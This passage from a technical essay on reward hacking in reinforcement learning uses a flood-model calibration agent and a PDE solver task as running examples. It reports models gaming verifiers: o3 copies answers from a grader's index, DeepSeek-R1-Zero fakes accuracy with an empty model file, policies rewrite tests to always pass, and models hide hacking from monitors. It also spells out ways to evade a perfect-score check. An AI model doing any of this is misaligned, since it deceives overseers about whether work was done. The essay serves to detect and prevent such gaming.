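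A test can also be correct but too weak to establish the claim being rewarded. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. To call it buggy, the model must give an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm. No finite set of tests can confirm that a function is correct, so one version of the reward accepts the answer "correct" whenever the tests find no bug. If a buggy function passes the tests, a model that bluffs by answering "correct" always earns the reward, while a model that honestly tries to show the bug earns it only if its counterexample works.

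Suppose four rollouts in a GRPO group of eight bluff on such a function, and the other four look for a counterexample, but only one finds it. Five rollouts then get a reward of 1 and three get 0. The average advantage is +0.77 for bluffing and −0.77 for looking for a counterexample, so the update teaches the policy to bluff. A simulator reward has the same weakness if it counts a design as safe whenever no violation is detected.

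### Passing the check without solving the task

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles about trains to test whether finished language models behave this way. The model sees descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and has to write a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual verifier checks whether the rule gives the right direction for each train in the puzzle. A list of the eastbound trains by name also passes this check, although it isn't a rule.

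Helff and colleagues detected such lists by checking each answer again on a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car had a new name but the same properties. A list of the old names fails on the copy, while a real rule still works. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which according to Helff and colleagues had no training with verifiable rewards, never used this shortcut. GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which had such training, used it repeatedly. GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Together, the models took 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. In some answers they listed the trains openly, and in others they hid the list inside something that looked like a rule.

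Finished models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show that the reward caused the behaviour. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same base model with the same method and changed only the verifier. With the usual verifier, a gap between the ordinary score and the score on renamed puzzles appeared midway through training and kept growing, but it stayed near zero when the verifier used renamed puzzles. This is strong evidence that training with a weak verifier can produce the shortcut, though it comes from a single kind of puzzle. The equivalent shortcut in RLVP would be a program that recognised its test cases and returned stored answers, but the hidden instances make this difficult.

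Agents with tools have many more ways to pass a check. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 a command line, Python and 15 minutes for tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. A program that the agent couldn't access recomputed the correct result, and a separate rule-based program searched the record of commands and file accesses for exploits. An agent could therefore be flagged for an exploit even if its answer was correct.

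In one log-search task, OpenAI's o3 listed the files in its workspace and found an index that the grader used, which already contained the answers. It copied them in two steps, instead of the roughly eight that an honest solution takes. In a machine-learning task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that would check its submission and saw that the program never loaded the trained model, so it made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file. Of the exploits by models that reveal their reasoning, 72% came with an explicit justification, usually in terms of efficiency. A monitor that relied only on the written reasoning would miss the other 28%.

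| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The harder versions offered the same exploits, but a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models exploited the harder versions at least as often as the easier ones, although the increases for individual models with rates near zero could be due to chance. Shortcuts also became more common in the train puzzles as the real solution became harder to find.

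DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero are the most informative pair to compare because they share an architecture and initial training. V3's later training relied mainly on imitation, and R1-Zero's on reinforcement learning. The 95% confidence interval for the exploit rate is 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero. Thaman also reports rates by task type, but V3's are as low as 0.4%, which is less than one exploit in the stated sample, so the overall rates are safer to use.

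The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models differ in their whole later training. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always lead to high exploit rates. The Claude 4.5 models had the lowest rates, although Thaman says their broader training process included reinforcement learning. The kind of reward and the other training probably matter too.

### Training on a reward with a known loophole

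*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts a set of small grid games that researchers designed in 2017 to study safety failures. Each game in one group has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, and it earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. It can also earn points by repeatedly stepping onto one arrow tile and back off.

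Without any training on the game, GPT-5-mini fell into such a loop even after writing in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. The prompt did not mention laps, so part of the problem was that the models had to guess the task. When Çağatan and Zhao told a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22, still far below the 48 that the Thinking model reached without the hint.

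They then used GRPO to train smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, these models scored badly on both the observed and hidden rewards, without the gap that appeared later. After training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models had an observed reward of about 22 in Boat Race and a hidden reward near 0, because they had learned the loop. In another game, Absent Supervisor, a shortcut through a penalised area increases the observed reward only when no supervisor is present. The 14-billion-parameter model ended with an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. It had improved on both but still used the shortcut.

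Çağatan and Zhao attribute these failures to poor exploration. In their account, the model is competent enough to find a nearby source of points at once, and then never tries the intended route. They tested several remedies. Crediting individual steps instead of whole episodes did not help, nor did a longer memory of past moves. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut. A small bonus for varied output had no effect, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

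The reported rewards suggest an additional reason the trained models kept looping in Boat Race. The Thinking model earned an observed reward of 24 by completing laps, barely more than the 22 the trained models earned with the loop. Even if the trained models had discovered laps, they would have had little incentive to switch. Better exploration can't fix a reward that is almost the same for the task and the exploit. HydroAgent's reward, as printed, has a worse version of this fault, because its improvement bonus can total more for many small gains than for a quick, good calibration.

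How each loophole arose affects what we can learn from these results about real projects. The grid games were deliberately designed so that the two rewards conflict. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also built in a loophole, by having the verifier check only the last two digits of a twelve-digit answer. Such experiments can show how a policy learns an existing exploit, but not how often ordinary rewards contain one. Thaman added no deliberate exploits and copied common evaluation practice, such as leaving the checking script where the agent can read it, although the tasks were meant to tempt agents into shortcuts. The bugs in Sims's simulator and the kernel tests were accidental, so they are better evidence that normal engineering leaves loopholes, but nobody counted the projects in which no exploit turned up.

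### What the policy can reach

The ways a policy can cheat depend on its interface. During training, HydroAgent's policy has four tools, only one of which changes the simulation, by setting 13 multipliers. In the evaluation by Li and colleagues, each agent, including the trained HydroAgent, instead works in a Linux terminal. It reads a task description, edits CREST's control file, runs the model and reads a file that lists simulated and observed flows side by side. Li and colleagues report no cheating in these tests, so the risks in the last column below are only possibilities.

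| Possible exploit | Four fixed tools | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter values that suit the metric but misrepresent the basin | Open | Open |
| Settings that trigger a numerical error | Open within the permitted ranges | Open for any value the simulator accepts |
| Changing the rainfall data or the evaluation dates | Closed | Open if the agent can write to those files |
| Copying observed flows into the simulated column | Closed | Open if the scorer trusts that file |
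| Replacing the simulator or the scoring program | Closed | Open if the agent can write to them |

The entries marked "closed" assume that the tools have no bugs. Fixed tools protect the checking code but not the metric, so they don't prevent damped floods or errors that cancel.

Copying the record would take one command and give a suspicious NSE of 1. Adding random errors to the copied flows would make the copying less obvious and evade a rule that flags perfect scores. If the errors have a standard deviation 30% as large as that of the observed flow, the NSE is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, above the human expert's 0.85 on the main test gauge. Nothing in the published results suggests that any agent did this on that gauge, where the best of the nine commercial models reached 0.754. A scorer could rule this out by rerunning CREST with the agent's final parameters and comparing the output with its own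 copy of the record.

In RLVP, the policy writes a whole program that the verifier runs, though it can't type commands and react to the results. Without isolation, that program could copy the reference solutions or alter the code that measures its error, and the validity gate would not detect either.

Thaman's benchmark gives the best available measurement of how much access matters. In a hardened version of its tasks, agents could read fewer files, could not change evaluation files, and faced stricter checks of their output and of each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so agents rarely needed the extra access to do the work. Reducing file access alone cut exploits by 37%, and protecting the evaluation files and tightening the output checks cut them by 42%. These figures cover only the exploits that Thaman's rules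 could detect, and a model trained against the hardened version might find others.

An agent can sometimes exploit checking code that it can read but not change, as R1-Zero's empty model file shows. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, by Li and colleagues, notes that reports on robot programs rarely state whether the agent can inspect its judge. A network connection would allow further exploits, such as finding leaked answers on the web. Thaman's benchmark does not cover these because its sandboxes had no network connection.

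## Testing and repairing the reward before and during training

Most of the exploits described so far existed before training began. A designer can therefore look for them without a policy, by running deliberately bad answers through the verifier and checking their scores. This takes minutes to days of CPU time, whereas HydroAgent's training took about 45 hours on four H100 GPUs.

### Hand-made bad answers

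The designer should write down the score each bad answer deserves before running the test, because almost any score is easy to justify afterwards. The table below does this for HydroAgent's reward. The honest run tries four settings, each better than the last, and ends at an NSE of 0.60 with a correlation of 0.8 and the right variability. The bad runs also try four settings unless the table gives another number, and only the slow climb and the damped flood improve on their first attempt. As before, the totals leave out the change-in-NSE term, count a missing NSE as zero, and assume that the trainer adds the turn and end rewards together. The last column uses the repaired reward proposed earlier, the clipped NSE plus small bonuses.

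| Hand-made answer | Expected score | Original reward | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest run, NSE 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.26 | 0.62 |
| Constant flow at the observed mean | 0 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| No flow at all, NSE −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.30 | −0.64 |
| Multipliers at their limits, NSE below −1 | −1 | −0.64 | −0.98 |
| Every simulation crashes | below −1 | −0.92 | −1.50 |
| 25 simulations, none evaluated | below −1 | 0.75 | −1.50 |
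| Slow climb over 16 settings, NSE 0.60 | 0.60 | 3.54 | 0.65 |
| Damped flood, NSE 0.64 | below 0.60 | 1.30 | 0.66 |

The original reward scores the slow climb far above an honest run that found an equally good calibration. It also gives 0.75 to a policy that runs 25 simulations and never evaluates one, if the environment lets the episode continue that long. The repaired reward fixes the second fault and reduces the slow climb's advantage to 0.03. The damped flood scores higher than the honest run under both formulas because the fault is in NSE, which changing the bonuses can't fix.

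To test the reward in RLVP, the designer can damage a working solver by flipping a sign, shifting the output by one grid cell or returning the initial state at every time. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents in changing simulated environments, tests its verifier in a similar way. Its developers altered correct sequences of actions, keeping some correct and making others wrong. The test has to include harmless changes because a verifier that rejects everything would pass a test made only of wrong answers.

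*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tests verifiers for mathematics, tool calls and code. One validator accepted none of 80 bad tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. In mathematics, a stricter checker accepted none of 60 wrong answers, where the original had accepted 10, and it still accepted all 40 right answers. However, it could parse only 76 of the 100 answers, down from 90, so it might reject correct answers in formats the test didn't include.

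Adding checks one at a time shows which ones help. Ray tested this on a code verifier with planted bugs. The verifier first accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs, partly because it counted printed text as a result. Requiring the function to return the value cut the number accepted to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero. In a mathematics verifier, a check for contradictory answers did not reduce the number of wrong answers accepted once the verifier required a clearly marked final answer.

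The imitation data need the same inspection. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the policy could overwrite its tests. Six models first imitated recorded solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, two of the six began to hack and their true reward collapsed. HydroAgent's imitation data came from GPT-5 calibration runs selected partly by their NSE, so the data could include a run that reached a high NSE by distorting the flood.

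### Searching the reward with a cheap optimiser

Hand-made answers test only for faults the designer has thought of. An optimiser with no built-in knowledge of hydrology can search for others by maximising the reward. Hydrologists already have suitable algorithms, which they have long used to calibrate models automatically.

The shuffled complex evolution algorithm (SCE-UA in its original University of Arizona version) starts with a random population of parameter sets, ranks them by score and divides them into groups called complexes. Within each complex, it repeatedly replaces poor parameter sets with new ones, mainly by reflecting them through the centre of better ones. It then pools all the complexes, ranks the parameter sets again and divides them into new complexes, so that the search in every complex can use good regions found by the others. Studies with 11 to 13 parameters used between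 11,000 and 23,000 model runs. At a minute per run, 11,000 runs of CREST would take one machine about a week.

Tolson and Shoemaker (2007), in *Dynamically dimensioned search algorithm for computationally efficient watershed model calibration*, designed a search for smaller budgets. Dynamically dimensioned search (DDS) keeps only the best parameter set found so far. At step i of a budget of m runs, it selects each parameter for change with probability

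$$P(i) = 1 - \frac{\ln i}{\ln m}$$

and changes at least one. With 11 multipliers and 1,000 runs, it changes all 11 at the first step, about five or six at step 32, and usually one or two at step 500. The search therefore starts by exploring widely and ends with small adjustments, much as a hydrologist works by hand.

Each change is a random draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20% of the parameter's range. If the new value falls outside the range, DDS reflects it back inside. For example, the soil-water multiplier has a lower limit of 0.1, so a proposed value of −0.1 becomes 0.3. DDS then runs the model with the new parameter set and keeps the set if the score is no worse. In two of four calibrations of another watershed model, DDS needed 15% to 20% as many runs as SCE to reach an equally good score.

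A DDS search of 1,000 runs takes about 17 hours at one minute per run. HydroAgent's training probably used between 35,000 and 49,000 CREST runs, so the search would add 2% to 3% to that number. The steps of one search must run in order, but searches from different starting points can run in parallel.

The designer then plots the flow for the highest-scoring solutions and checks their peaks, water balance and performance on another storm. If a hydrologist would reject these solutions, the reward needs repair before training. A more direct method is to search for solutions that score well but that a hydrologist would reject, for instance by maximising NSE among calibrations whose peak is at least 30% too low. In the ten-hour record used earlier, a simulation whose only error is a peak of 91 instead of 130 scores 0.89. Li and colleagues' rubric rates that score "very good", so the simulation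 would pass if NSE were the only target.

Searching the multipliers tests only the simulator and the metric. To test the bonuses for intermediate steps, the optimiser has to vary the sequence of tool calls, and for RLVP it has to vary programs. Ray searched over answer templates using verifiers with planted bugs. On mathematics, the search reached an average reward of 0.967, but only 15.4% of its answers were correct. Random queries found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. A search with no language model is therefore enough to expose a bad verifier, but the templates were written to include exploits, so these figures don't show how fast a policy would find an unknown one.

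### Warning signs during training

Once training starts, a rising reward can come from progress or exploitation, so the designer needs measurements that don't affect the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of reference judges. One verifier used for training agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of judgements, and its score tracked the panel's closely, but the panel still rejected 15% to 21% of the newly credited items on medical questions and 19% to 28% on science questions. In HydroAgent, the equivalent would be the peak error, volume error and NSE on a storm that the reward never uses.

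| Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Reward rises while the NSE on a held-out storm stalls | The policy is fitting one record or exploiting the metric |
| Multipliers pile up at their limits | The model lacks a process, the limits are too tight, or extreme values trigger an error |
| More turns and simulations without a better fit | The policy is collecting bonuses for intermediate steps |
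| High scores vanish at a finer time step | The score depends on numerical error |
| Reward jumps within a few updates | The policy has found an exploit or a much better method |
| Final scores cluster just above the target | The target bonus matters more than the fit |

Most of these signs also have harmless explanations. Suppose the designer counts a multiplier as near a limit when it lies in the outer 1% at either end of its range. If 11 multipliers were spread evenly over their ranges, about 20% of calibrations would have at least one near a limit by chance. It is much stronger evidence of a problem if the same multiplier is near the same limit in most rollouts. The designer can widen that limit in a few test runs to see whether the fit keeps improving.

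The time-step test is easiest to see in the swimming creatures from Karl Sims's simulator. The energy of a part twitching at ωh = 0.1 grew by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 steps. Halving the step size over the same period reduces that factor to about 150 (1.0025^2,000). For slow motion at ωh = 0.01, halving the step size reduces the factor only from 1.11 to 1.05. A flood model's best parameters can depend somewhat on its time step, so the designer should look for large drops in score rather than small changes.

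A reward that shows no sign of gaming early in training may still be gamed later. Gupta and Joshi cite a run with a deterministic logic checker in which the training score and the true reward began to diverge only at about step 250. Li and colleagues tested HydroAgent at step 90. Steps in different projects aren't equivalent, but a designer who extends a run should keep monitoring it.

### Predicting when hacking will take over

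If a loophole remains, the designer may want to know how long training can continue before the policy mostly exploits it. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, try to predict this before the run starts. If H_t is the share of rollouts that hack at step t, they define the onset as

$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \ge 0.5\}.$$

They collected 325 GRPO runs on programming problems, with more than 19 million rollouts, using Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the policy could write its own version of the function that tested its code. In the others, it could hard-code the answers to examples shown in the prompt.

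SimHack doesn't simulate the network's weights. For each prompt, it tracks the probability that a rollout is correct, hacks or does neither. It samples a batch from these probabilities, scores it as GRPO would, and updates an offset Δ that records how training has shifted the log-odds of correct and hacking answers:

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1+\eta_t A_t)\odot\Delta_t + \eta_t b_t$$

Here η_t depends on the learning rate, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. SimHack calculates A_t and b_t from the sampled batch, using coefficients fitted to real runs. A_t strengthens or weakens existing shifts, and b_t lets a successful hack on one prompt raise the chance of hacking on others.

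Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, then predicted the onset for eight training recipes with the larger model. The recipes differed in learning rate, prompt order and number of rollouts. The researchers compared the predictions with ten real runs of each recipe.

| Method | Error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
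| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

An 11.3% error is about 23 steps if the onset is at step 200. One of the eight recipes has zero error for both methods, probably because its runs never reached 50% and so their onset was counted as the last step. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. SimHack's advantage almost disappears for the earliest fifth of onsets, which matter most to someone deciding when a run is still safe. Its loss there is 7.9%, against 8.3% for the five real runs.

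The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and one large run takes about 49, so the method saves computation once a designer compares more than about three recipes. Deng and colleagues used it to choose four orderings of the training problems. In real runs, the onset came 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones, and accuracy before the onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

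In these runs, the initial rate of hacking also didn't determine its onset. The onset came earlier with more rollouts per prompt, presumably because they make a rare exploit easier to find. If a policy hacks once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 rollouts has a 1.6% chance of containing a hack, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance. Increasing the GRPO group size therefore improves the baseline but also speeds up the discovery of loopholes.

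SimHack needs earlier runs on the same set of prompts and a detector that labels each rollout, so it can't predict an exploit that nobody has recognised. Its tests cover two loopholes, one kind of task and one family of models. In flood calibration, there is no clear boundary between a peak damped by hacking and one damped by ordinary error, so the designer would have to choose one, such as a high NSE with a peak error above 30%.

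### Detecting hacking inside the model

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, looked for signs of hacking in the policy's internal activations. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on programming problems and allowed them to rewrite the test function. The policies tried this from the start but mostly failed, because they wrote tests that their own code didn't pass. After about ten steps they returned to solving the problems, with little success. From about step 25 they rewrote the tests again, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always passed.

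Too little reward from correct solutions seems to cause the return to hacking. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to an update, hacking returned sooner. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding correct solutions without hacking, while the weaker Llama model still went back to hacking. This seems to conflict with SimHack's finding that hacking began earlier when training started with easy problems than it did with many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering groups the hard problems at the end, where correct answers are rare. Both results are consistent with mixing solvable tasks into the whole run.

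To detect hacking, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in that one described taking a shortcut. They averaged the difference in activations over 60 pairs to get a direction d, then projected each rollout's activations onto d to get its shortcut score. A randomly chosen hacking rollout scored above a randomly chosen honest one 97% of the time. For directions representing unrelated properties, such as formality, the figure was 51% to 57%.

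They then used the score in training. Let z be a rollout's shortcut score, standardised within its GRPO group. Their better method changes a reward r to

$$r' = r\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)\quad\text{when } z>0,$$

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1, and α is the strength of the penalty. Other rollouts keep their reward. The table gives the results for Phi-4-mini. The authors measured hacking with write access to the tests and accuracy without it.

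| Training | Hack rate | Accuracy on LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Write access, no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Write access, penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Write access, shortcut-score penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| No write access, no intervention | 2.5% | 15.2% |

For the Llama model, the shortcut penalty cut the hack rate from 78.9% to 15.1%, and training without write access cut it to 1.9%. Removing write access worked better than any attempt to penalise its use. Wu and Tang say that restricting permissions is simpler, and that they granted write access to study hacking under controlled conditions.

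The penalty is also harsher than the "discount" the paper describes. With the paper's α of 2, a rollout with z = 1 has its reward multiplied by −0.46, and even a correct solution with a score barely above average loses all its reward. This should harm training on honest solutions, but accuracy without write access barely changed, at 15.0%, so the code may differ from the printed formula.

The direction d hardly changed during ordinary training, with or without hacking. Wu and Tang don't report the same check for models trained against the shortcut score, where a policy could gain reward by changing how it represents shortcuts. In flood calibration, a policy that proposes a damped flood because it earns a high reward may not represent this as a shortcut, so the shortcut score might not flag it.

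### What each repair fixes

| Repair | Addresses | Leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second solver or finer resolution | Numerical errors and bugs in one solver | A bad metric, errors common to both solvers | More simulation |
| Hidden and rotating instances | Stored answers, fitting a single storm | Faults that recur in every instance | More data |
| Physical limits and conservation checks | Impossible parameters, water created from nothing | Plausible but wrong calibrations | Rejected good answers if the limits are too tight |
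| Scoring in a separate process | Tampering with the reference or score | Exploits through permitted outputs | Some engineering |
| Stronger KL penalty | Degenerate text, fast spread of rare exploits | Exploits close to the starting policy | Slower learning |
| Early stopping | Harm after an exploit spreads | The exploit itself | Lost training |

Rerunning a result at a second resolution takes little extra computation if the verifier does it selectively. In HydroAgent, a group of eight rollouts may run CREST about 110 times. Repeating only the best rollout's final calibration at half the time step adds the equivalent of two runs, or about 2%, and the verifier can use the lower of the two scores. For RLVP's Darcy problem, it is better to compare the program's coarse output with a reference computed on a much finer grid, because rerunning both the program and the reference on a finer grid would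 miss an approximation error they share.

RLVP already uses hidden instances. HydroAgent could do the same by letting the policy calibrate on one storm and computing the reward on another, which would take one extra simulation at the end of each episode. All eight rollouts in a group would need the same hidden storm, or a rollout could earn a higher reward just because its storm was easier. This test would catch a calibration that compensates for a dam release in one record, but not a policy's tendency to damp every flood.

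Parameter limits block some impossible values. In tests by Li and colleagues, weaker commercial models repeatedly proposed such values, including a negative share of paved ground, and the environment rejected them. But the soil-water multiplier can vary by a factor of 100 within its limits. Checking that the model conserves water doesn't determine the right value either, because a model with shallow soil and one with deep soil can both pass.

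Scoring in a separate process should come first because it removes a class of exploits for little effort. The policy's program outputs an array or a list of parameters, and a process running under another account computes the score from its own copy of the reference.

The KL penalty is imprecise here because it measures changes in the probability of text, not changes in the simulated physics. Writing 0.1 instead of 1.0 for the soil-water multiplier changes very little text but removes 90% of the soil's storage. Early stopping requires a measurement the policy hasn't exploited. Waiting until half the rollouts hack the reward is late, so the designer should return to a checkpoint from before the rise in hacking or set a lower threshold.

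### Do patches select for subtler exploits?

Each repair removes the exploits the designer can see. Critics object that training then favours undetected ones, so the reward appears to have fewer flaws while the policy gets harder to check.

Deng and colleagues cite work by Bowen Baker and others (2025) in which models learned to hide their hacking once a monitor's verdict affected the reward. Wu and Tang's policies switched methods when the first one failed. In Ray's experiments, a single round of altering the successful exploits produced a set in which every answer fooled the flawed verifier.

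Other patches have worked. During reinforcement learning with the *Gaia2* verifier, an agent learned to overwhelm the verifier's language-model judge with its outputs. The developers added a general style check, which prevented further hacking in follow-up experiments. Helff and colleagues' renamed train puzzles and Thaman's hardened environment also stopped most of the exploits they targeted. None of these results rules out exploits that the researchers couldn't detect.

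The outcome probably depends on what the patch checks. A rule that rejects a perfect NSE targets only one symptom of copying, and the policy can hide it by adding noise. Rerunning CREST with the submitted parameters makes any form of copying useless. A patch like this, which removes the benefit of cheating, gives the policy less to adapt to. The objection is strongest for penalties based on a detector, so the designer should keep at least one detector out of the reward and use it only for monitoring. It also matters whether honest work can earn a reward, because if it can't, training has little to reinforce except the next exploit.

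### A judge that reads the flow plot

Li and colleagues propose a different repair for NSE. A vision-language model would assess the calibration from a plot of the simulated flow, the observed flow and the difference between them, as a hydrologist does. They expect this to make the metric less dependent on peaks and single events, and to help with the peak error that grew on their main test gauge.

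The proposal addresses a real fault, since hydrologists do look at the shape of the curve. But it would put a learned judge back into the reward, and training could amplify the judge's consistent errors, as it did in CriticHack. Plots of river flow may be easier to judge than robot videos, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

A plot also contains less information than the numbers behind it. Sixty days of hourly flow make 1,440 values, so on a plot 1,000 pixels wide, a delay of one hour is smaller than a pixel. Choosing an axis is also like choosing a metric, because a linear scale emphasizes floods and flattens the dry periods. Code can compute the peak error, delay and volume exactly, and gates on those values would target the known faults of NSE without a judge.

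One of HydroAgent's written diagnoses described a simulation as "well-calibrated" with a "minimal" timing error, even though it had an NSE of 0.22, a peak of 375 against an observed 623, and a delay of 32 hours. A reward based on that judgement would have reinforced a calibration that underestimated the flood peak by 40%.

A visual judge is safer in HydroAgent than in RLVP because HydroAgent's policy can vary only 11 multipliers, so it can't draw arbitrary patterns to fool the judge, while RLVP's policy controls every value in the output. Before adding a judge to the reward, a designer could ask hydrologists to rank a few hundred plots, including damped floods and the best results from DDS, and measure how often the judge agrees with them. Until the judge does well on this test, it is more useful outside the reward, where it can flag calibrations with a high NSE but a strange-looking curve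 for a person to check.

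## Judging whether the trained model has learned the task

Even with a sound reward, a model can score higher after training without getting better at the task. It may have memorised its training cases, made more attempts or had a lucky run. Each question below tests one of these explanations.

| Question about a reported gain | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Does it appear on new basins or equations? | The model memorised its training cases |
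| Does it hold in a different time period? | The calibration fits chance features of one record |
| Do other metrics improve as well? | The model exploits the reward's metric |
| Did both models run the same number of simulations? | The better model just tried more often |
| Is it larger than the spread over repeated runs? | The difference is luck |
| Does the model beat a classical optimiser? | The task never needed a language model |

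Repeated runs differ for two reasons. The same trained model gives different outputs when sampled again, and retraining with another random seed gives a different model. Testing a single model several times measures only the first kind of variation.

The number of simulations matters because HydroAgent's published score is the best NSE in an episode, which more attempts can raise but not lower. If 5% of random parameter settings in a basin reached an NSE of 0.6, random search would find such a setting 54% of the time with 15 tries and 5% of the time with one.

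### The split-sample test

Hydrologists have a standard test for calibrations that fit only one record. Vít Klemeš set it out in *Operational Testing of Hydrological Simulation Models* (1986). The modeller divides the gauge record into two periods, A and B, calibrates on A, and scores the result on B:

$$\hat\theta_A = \arg\max_\theta \mathrm{NSE}_A(\theta), \qquad \text{test score} = \mathrm{NSE}_B(\hat\theta_A)$$

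The modeller then swaps the periods and repeats the test. Klemeš accepts a model only if both test scores are good enough and similar to each other.

The test can catch the calibration in the earlier example of a storm with a dam release, which scored 0.955 by making the soil hold too little water. Suppose the dam stays shut in the next storm, the gauge records 20, 40, 60, 50 and 30 cubic metres per second, and the model gives 20, 50, 100, 50 and 30. The squared errors add up to 1,700 and the squared deviations from the mean to 1,000, so the NSE is −0.70.

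Klemeš also described stricter tests for harder uses. If the model has to work under a changed climate, the modeller calibrates it on wet years and tests it on dry ones, or the reverse. If it has to work on a river without a gauge, the modeller calibrates it on one basin and tests it on a similar one nearby.

HydroAgent's evaluation holds out gauges but not time periods. The four test gauges appear in neither stage of training, so the policy can't have memorised them. But at each one, the policy reads the flow record, adjusts the multipliers to match it, and is scored on the same two months. Li and colleagues list only one window per gauge. Their results therefore show how well the policy fits a new record, but not how well the calibrated model would predict the next flood.

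Choosing the best of many attempts adds to the problem. Suppose 15 calibrations are equally good, but their scores on this record vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05 in NSE. The highest-scoring one will look about 0.09 better than it is.

A split-sample test would need no retraining, but one of the 11 adjustable multipliers sets how wet the soil is when the simulation begins, and a value fitted to July 2018 does not apply to another summer. The evaluator could keep the other ten at their fitted values, start CREST several months before the second period so that soil moisture settles by itself, and score only the second period.

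### HydroAgent's results on four gauges

Li and colleagues compare the untuned model, the model after SFT alone, and the final model after GRPO.

| Gauge | Basin (km²) | Untuned | SFT only | SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02338660 (main test gauge) | 329 | 0.65 | −17.53 | 0.68 |
| 01403060 | 2,033 | −0.15 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 07144100 | 3,209 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| 06279500 | 40,792 | −1.41 | −2.27 | −0.84 |
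| Reported mean | | −0.14 | −4.79 | +0.20 |

One gauge's score of −17.53 accounts for 92% of the SFT-only total. Without that gauge, the mean scores are −0.41 for the untuned model, −0.54 for the SFT-only model and 0.07 for the final model, so imitation training looks slightly harmful instead of catastrophic. The largest basin also distorts the comparison. It contributes 39% of the final model's total gain over the untuned one, yet the final calibration there is still worse than predicting the mean flow. If every score below zero counts as zero, because a forecaster could use the mean flow instead, the final model still has the highest average, at 0.43, compared with 0.25 for the untuned model and 0.16 for the SFT-only model.

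The main test gauge has two reported scores, 0.68 in the table and 0.61 in the appendix text. The appendix text reports a gain of 18.14 over the SFT-only model, which implies 0.61. The reported mean of 0.20 and median of 0.50 also fit 0.61 better, since the table's values give 0.22 and 0.53. If 0.61 is correct, training made the model worse on this gauge, because the untuned model scored 0.65.

Two other gauges have different values in the table and the flow plot captions. The table gives 0.40 for gauge 01403060 and 0.65 for gauge 07144100, while the captions give 0.42 and 0.68. These numbers may come from different evaluation runs. An appendix also lists three of the four gauges as still awaiting evaluation, although the table has results for all four.

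The published table has one value per gauge and no measure of spread, although Li and colleagues ran each of the larger commercial models four times. The disagreement of 0.07 on the main gauge is more than twice the 0.03 gain in the table. If training had no effect and each gauge were equally likely to go up or down, all four would improve one time in 16. If the main gauge's value is 0.61, only three improved, and at least three would improve by chance five times in 16.

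Li and colleagues also report relative changes in other metrics. Correlation was unchanged or better on every gauge, which is evidence that the improvement is real. Some of the percentages are hard to interpret. A percentage change in NSE depends on how close the starting value is to zero, so a rise from −0.15 to 0.40 looks enormous while one from 0.34 to 0.65 looks moderate. They also report that timing errors shrank by more than 200% in the largest case, but an error can't shrink by more than 100%.

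At the main gauge, NSE rose by at most 0.03, while the peak-ratio error grew by 163%. The trained model may well be the worse choice for flood warnings at that gauge.

### What GRPO contributed to HydroAgent

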